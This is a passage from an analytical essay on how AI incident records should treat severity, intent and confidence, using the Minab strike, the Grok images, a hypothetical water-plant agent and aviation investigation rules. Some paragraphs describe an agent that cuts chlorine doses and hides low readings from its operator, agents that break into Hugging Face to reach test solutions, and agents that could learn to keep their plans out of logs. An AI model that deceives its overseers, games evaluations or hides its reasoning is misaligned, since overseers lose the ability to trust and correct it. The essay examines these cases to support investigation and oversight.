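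The Minab strike is at level 4 for severity, but assessors using the triage procedure would exclude it as a military use, like Lavender, before considering the harm. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own but defer to those in existing law. The *Playbook* leaves Minab out because officers approved the target, which means nobody had lost control of the software. The strike might have passed the *Playbook*'s cost test, since 150 deaths at $10 million each come to $1.5 billion, slightly more than the $1.4 billion cut-off.

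The Hugging Face intrusion has the lowest severity but could still trigger an international response. MIT FutureTech's levels, when applied to an incident, measure harm that has already occurred, but loss of developer control triggers escalation before anyone is hurt. SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers also applies before any injury.

The classification of the Grok case depends on how assessors count the images. The triage procedure lets them treat millions of images as one incident because they share a root cause. But SB 53's catastrophe threshold is limited to casualties and property damage, so even a very large number of sexual images would not reach it.

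These three disagreements come from rules on scope, timing and counting, not from intent. States of mind matter most in the TASRA column, where the Grok entry depends on whether xAI's leaders expected a substantial risk. In a Washington Post article listed under *Incident 1329* in the AI Incident Database, someone who worked with the image generator said that labelling AI-made nudes of people had become acceptable by the summer of 2025. If the leaders understood the risk, "wilful indifference" fits better.

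The operator's motive has little effect on how these frameworks classify the case, and less than whether the agent evaded him. If he lowered the dose to kill people, only the TASRA entry would change, to criminal weaponization, unless he also aimed to destroy a protected group. If instead he was careful and the agent showed him false readings, TASRA would probably classify the deaths as worse than expected, the *Playbook* as a Deviation and SB 53 as a catastrophe. The triage procedure would also escalate the case at once if he had lost control of the agent he built.

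The AI Incident Database publishes codes for intent, which software assigns using the MIT taxonomy. The database's *Incident 1492* lists AI as the main cause of the Minab strike, the intent as "Unintentional" and the type of risk as a lack of capability or robustness. The Grok entry also lists AI as the main cause, but the intent as "Intentional". MIT defines intent by whether the outcome was expected, so this code does not mean that anyone wished the victims harm.

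Both entries list AI as the main cause, although officers approved the strike and users typed the requests for images. The Minab entry is based on two press reports, one of them a Guardian article headlined "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing".

### Leaving intent out

Gomez and colleagues rejected intent as a criterion on practical grounds. The first decisions after a disaster rarely depend on motive, and waiting to establish one before issuing a warning could make the warning too late.

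The best reply is that some urgent decisions do depend on intent. If the water-plant operator was careless, officials can restore the dose and tell residents to boil their water, but they must also lock him out of the controls if he meant to kill people. At one plant, officials can suspend everyone's access, including the agent's, for a few days while they learn more. But posting guards at every plant in the country makes sense only if somebody is planning more attacks, and officials cannot judge that without some view of motive.

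A second argument is that evidence of intent is often missing. In an early exercise by CSET, two annotators independently classified each of 100 AI incidents and recorded its "probable level of intent" (AI Incident Database, *CSETv0*). They judged 72 incidents accidental and 4 deliberate or expected, and marked the other 24 as unclear.

A gap of 24 per cent is large but not unusual. In 44 of the 100 incidents, the annotators could not tell whether harm had occurred or had been narrowly avoided, and that is not a reason to remove harm from the classification. The more serious problem is that CSET's question about intent was easy to answer, because its "deliberate or expected" class includes any incident in which the system behaved roughly as one of the responsible people expected. The water-plant agent lowered the dose to save money, as its operator had instructed, so the incident could go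 in that class whether he meant to kill people or was negligent. If annotators had needed to separate the two, they would probably have marked more incidents as unclear.

Severity can also be disputed. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, reports about 3 million images over 12 days. That averages more than 10,000 an hour, but Gomez and colleagues report a peak of only 6,700. The two counts probably cover different kinds of image. Researchers could settle this by agreeing on a definition and counting again, but counting images would not show what xAI's staff had expected.

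### How outcomes affect judgments of intent

People also judge what someone intended partly by how things turned out. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed one form of this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. In both, the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. Of the people who read about harm, 82 per cent said he had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of the others said he had helped it intentionally.

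The result has held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychological experiments in laboratories around the world. It tested the chairman's story on almost 8,000 people and found an even larger difference than Knobe had.

Because Knobe compared a bad side effect with a good one, his result does not show that people infer more intent from 60 deaths than from six. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde came closer to testing this in *Mens Rea Ascription, Expertise and Outcome Effects* (2017), a survey of French professional judges. The judges were more willing to call a side effect intentional when it was worse, so legal training evidently did not remove this tendency.

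Outcomes also affect how people judge decisions. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey told students about medical decisions, including an operation that carried a small risk of death. The students rated the decision more highly when the patient survived than when the patient died, although they knew everything the doctor had known. The students who were asked said the outcome should not affect their ratings.

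Suppose two operators in different cities ignore the same warning and lower the dose by the same amount. Heavy rain falls on only one of the cities, and 60 people there die. The rain isn't evidence of what either operator intended, yet these experiments suggest that many people would consider the conduct of the operator in that city more deliberate. An assessor who rates severity first and intent second could therefore count the deaths twice, once in each rating.

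Supporters of an intent field have two good replies. The first is that the size of a harm can be legitimate evidence of intent. The judges in the Myanmar case relied partly on the scale of the violence, and soldiers have to make many decisions to burn hundreds of villages. A death toll is evidence of intent to the extent that the people under investigation controlled it, but at the water plant much of the toll depended on the weather.

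In the other reply, Knobe argues that the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly moral, so people, including his subjects, use it correctly when they take the harm into account. If he is right, an assessor and a newspaper reader may both use "intentional" correctly and still disagree with the Model Penal Code. Assessors could avoid much of this confusion by recording narrower facts, such as whether the operator had read the warning and what he thought would happen.

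Beliefs about intent can also distort severity ratings. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Ames and Fiske asked people to estimate a town's losses from a water shortage. Everyone saw the same figures, but people who believed that a man had diverted the water on purpose gave higher estimates than those who believed the shortage was unintentional.

The software behind the MIT tracker partly guards against this. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a two-step process. A language model first reads the press reports, summarises the incident, lists the harms and codes the causes, including intent. It then rates severity using only structured information about the harms. Mylius removed the reports' commentary from this second step because it had contributed to misclassifications. Even so, spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents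 might have a severity rating that differs from a human's by one or two points.

This process keeps the reporters' opinions from influencing the severity rating, but the severity of the harm can still influence the intent code, because the model assigns that code after reading about the deaths. A better test would give one assessor a file that ends before the harm occurs, then compare that assessor's view of intent with the view of someone who has read everything. A large difference would be a reason to check whether the later facts were evidence of intent or only bad luck.

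### Keeping intent in

Someone who causes harm deliberately can adapt to whatever stops the first attempt. A minimum chlorine dose protects a city's water supply from a negligent operator, but an operator who wants to kill people can look for another way to poison it.

Investigators misread such an attack in June 1994, when members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. The police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had called an ambulance for his wife, and searched his home for chemicals. In March 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 more people. A correct finding might not have prevented the second attack, but it would have given the police more reason to pursue the cult.

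The same case supports the other side, because Kono was innocent. Police and journalists treated him as a culprit for months while his wife lay in a coma. Attributing intent too quickly can ruin an innocent person's life and leave the real attackers free.

Remedies also depend on intent. If the planners at Minab trusted an outdated record, the US military needs better data and more staff to check it. If they suspected that children were in the building and went ahead, better data would not have stopped them, and the military would need to change its rules or its commanders. The same applies to machines. An engineer can replace a faulty chlorine sensor, but if an agent has learned to conceal low readings, its operator may have to withdraw every copy.

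Opponents can answer that engineers need to know the mechanism rather than the motive, since an independent chlorine alarm would help against a faulty sensor, a careless operator or a deceptive agent. This argument is strong for the first repairs, but weaker when money is limited and officials have to choose between replacing sensors, retraining staff and withdrawing a model that thousands of other organisations use.

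Victims have a different reason to care whether intent is classified. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment also expresses a community's condemnation of an act. The name of the offence is part of that condemnation. The Koebel brothers' convictions for common nuisance did not express condemnation for the deaths in Walkerton. Families would learn even less about whether anybody had wronged them from a database that records only "60 deaths, level 3".

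The best reply is that a label such as "murder" should come from a body that can hear a defence and test the evidence, which an assessor with a handful of press reports cannot do. If the label turns out to be wrong, the families may also suffer a second time when it is withdrawn. Supporters of an intent field can accept this for accusations of crime and still object to a record that leaves out the question of intent entirely.

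Finally, they argue that labels without intent can shelter people who deserve blame. Classifying the Minab strike under "lack of capability or robustness" draws attention to software, even if the decisive failure was a commander's. The effect may grow as AI systems improve. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) reports an experiment with 347 participants that tested reactions to an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. People were willing to call the system reckless, and the results suggested that the more sophisticated it seemed, the more blame moved from its human user to the machine.

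Many labels that seem neutral, such as "accident" and "unintentional", are findings about intent. In 2001 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, banned "accident" from its pages because the word suggests that nobody could have predicted or prevented an injury. A scheme that leaves intent out would call the Minab episode a strike on a school and give the number of dead. In a scheme that has a field for intent, the neutral entry is "undetermined".

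### A separate entry with a confidence level

These arguments conflict less if severity and intent are recorded separately, and if the entry for intent includes the assessor's confidence and a review date. Governments already handle cyberattacks similarly, because their analysts often know what an attack did long before they know who ordered it or why.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) divides attribution into tactical, operational and strategic levels. At the tactical level, analysts work out how the attackers got in. At the operational level, they reconstruct the whole attack and profile the attacker. At the strategic level, they assess who was responsible and what the attacker wanted. Confidence can be high on one level and low on another, so a single confidence rating for the whole case would hide useful information.

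A US intelligence assessment from January 2017, *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections*, uses this method. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had high confidence that President Putin had ordered an influence campaign aimed at the 2016 election. They also agreed that one aim of Putin and his government was to help Donald Trump's chances, but the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that judgement while the NSA had only moderate confidence.

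US intelligence standards also require analysts to distinguish probability from confidence. Probability is how likely a claim is to be true, while confidence depends on the quality of the evidence behind the judgement. After reading one press report, an assessor might put the chance that the water-plant operator had read the warning at 70 per cent. After examining the operator's computer for six months, the assessor might still say 70 per cent, but new evidence would be less likely to change that estimate.

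The entry needs a review date because evidence about intent can change, as it did after the NotPetya attack of June 2017. The malware encrypted computers and demanded a payment, so it looked like extortion, and a database could have listed it as a crime for profit. Within days, researchers found that paying could not restore the data and concluded that the attackers wanted to destroy it. In February 2018 the British government announced that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible.

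Confidence ratings can be wrong, especially when outsiders cannot see the evidence. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no active programmes. A rating is therefore more useful if the assessor also lists the evidence and explains what would change the finding.

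AI incident databases already record some information about uncertainty. Giudici and colleagues describe columns for confidence and missing information alongside the severity ratings in the MIT tracker's data. According to Mylius, the software also stores a short justification for every decision. But the confidence rating he describes applies to the analysis of an incident as a whole, so a reader cannot tell from it that the death toll is certain and the intent is a guess. Gomez and colleagues' procedure attaches a confidence level to its finding on causation, and assessors could do the same for intent without letting it affect the decision to escalate.

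The AI Incident Database covers the Hugging Face intrusion in *Incident 1604*, with dated notes on how the case developed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI attributed it to its own models on 21 July, and outside researchers published a technical reconstruction on 25 September. The entry has no code for intent. Its summary mentions that the agents reached test solutions, which a reader could mistake for their motive. A separate entry on motive could record the outside investigators' conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, along with the limits of the evidence.

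### Safety investigation without blame

In aviation, different investigators handle learning from an accident and assigning blame for it. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Police and courts can pursue blame and liability in separate proceedings.

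The rules are meant to make people willing to talk to investigators. A mechanic who fears prison may hide a mistake that could bring down another aircraft. Annex 13 therefore restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a competent authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely damage to future investigations. Under its timetable, investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish the final one within a year. If the final report takes longer, they should issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

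Air accident investigators consider intent even though they do not assign blame. If they suspect unlawful interference, such as a hijacking or a bomb, they must immediately inform the aviation security authorities. In March 2015 a Germanwings aircraft crashed in the French Alps and killed all 150 people aboard. The French safety investigators concluded that the co-pilot had flown it into the ground deliberately. They needed that finding to recommend anything useful, and they called for clearer rules on when doctors may warn the authorities about a pilot's mental illness.

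Investigators can also identify the act that caused a disaster without saying whether the person meant to kill anyone. In October 1999 EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 217 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the relief first officer's movements of the controls had caused the crash, but said it had not determined why he made them. Egyptian officials rejected the finding and blamed a mechanical fault.

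AI has no established equivalent of aviation's Annex 13, which gives the state's investigator unrestricted control over the wreckage. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face intrusion needed OpenAI's permission. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews nine safety-critical industries, finds that AI incident reporting is not yet in wide use and that there is little guidance on how to design the institutions for it.

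The Annex 13 model would need other changes too. It covers civil aircraft, so an AI version with the same scope would leave out Minab. The case for confidentiality is also different for software, because an engineer may stop talking if the police can read her statement, but an agent's existing logs will not change if a prosecutor has a copy. Investigators could share the logs and keep the interviews confidential. Developers would also have to keep the logs out of training, or agents might learn not to record their plans.

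The strongest objection is that safety investigators may find the best evidence of a crime and be unable to hand it over. Annex 13 deals with this through an exception that lets an authority in each country decide when to disclose evidence. Witnesses will stop cooperating if the authority discloses too readily, but if it almost never does, a company could make damaging admissions to safety investigators to keep them from being disclosed.

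### The water plant from day one to year two

The table shows how a record based on these ideas might develop for the reckless operator. The severity level is settled almost immediately, but the entries for intent take much longer.

| Entry | Day 1 | Day 15 | Month 6 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 52 | 60 | 60 |
| Severity level for physical harm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Did the lower dose cause the deaths? | Possibly; low confidence | Yes; moderate confidence | Yes; high confidence | Yes; high confidence |
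| What was the agent's aim? | Undetermined | Undetermined | Savings; moderate confidence | Savings; moderate confidence |
| What was the operator's state of mind? | Undetermined | Undetermined | At least negligent, high confidence; reckless, low confidence | Reckless; high confidence |
| Finding by a court | None | None | None | Manslaughter |
| Next review | Day 15 | Month 6 | End of the trial | Any appeal or new evidence |

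On day one, health officials tell residents to boil their water, and the regulator suspends the agent and copies its logs. None of these steps depends on why the dose fell. By day 15, laboratory results have linked the illness to the water. Investigators have also found the engineer's warning in the operator's inbox, but they do not know whether he read it, so his state of mind remains undetermined.

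Over the next few months, safety investigators run copies of the agent in a simulated plant. When they guarantee the savings in advance, the copies leave the chlorine alone. This suggests that the agent was pursuing savings, but confidence stays moderate because a simulation may differ from the real plant. The danger was obvious enough to establish negligence. A colleague then tells the investigators in a protected interview that the operator had discussed the warning with her. Her memory is vague, so the entry for recklessness has low confidence.

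The police cannot use that interview, but they later recover the operator's email reply to the engineer, in which he said he would take the chance. In the second year, he is convicted of manslaughter. The assessors raise their confidence in the finding of recklessness, add the verdict on a separate line, and keep the earlier versions visible.

The separate line would matter even more if the jury had acquitted him. An acquittal would mean that prosecutors had not proved their case beyond a reasonable doubt. The assessors could still consider recklessness more likely than not and record both findings without contradiction.

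Starting with "undetermined" also avoids giving people an explanation they may keep believing after it is corrected. Johnson and Seifert called this the continued influence effect. In their 1994 study, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed paint and gas cylinders carelessly stored in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. If the first entry for the water plant had been "accident" or "sabotage", some people would probably have kept believing it after the trial.

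Somebody has to pay for the reviews this kind of record requires, and volunteers who maintain a database may never return to an old entry. Publishing "reckless; low confidence" six months after 60 deaths could also prejudice a jury or expose an innocent operator to the treatment Kono received. Assessors could keep low-confidence findings about identifiable people confidential until the trial, but the public would then have to trust a record it could not fully see.
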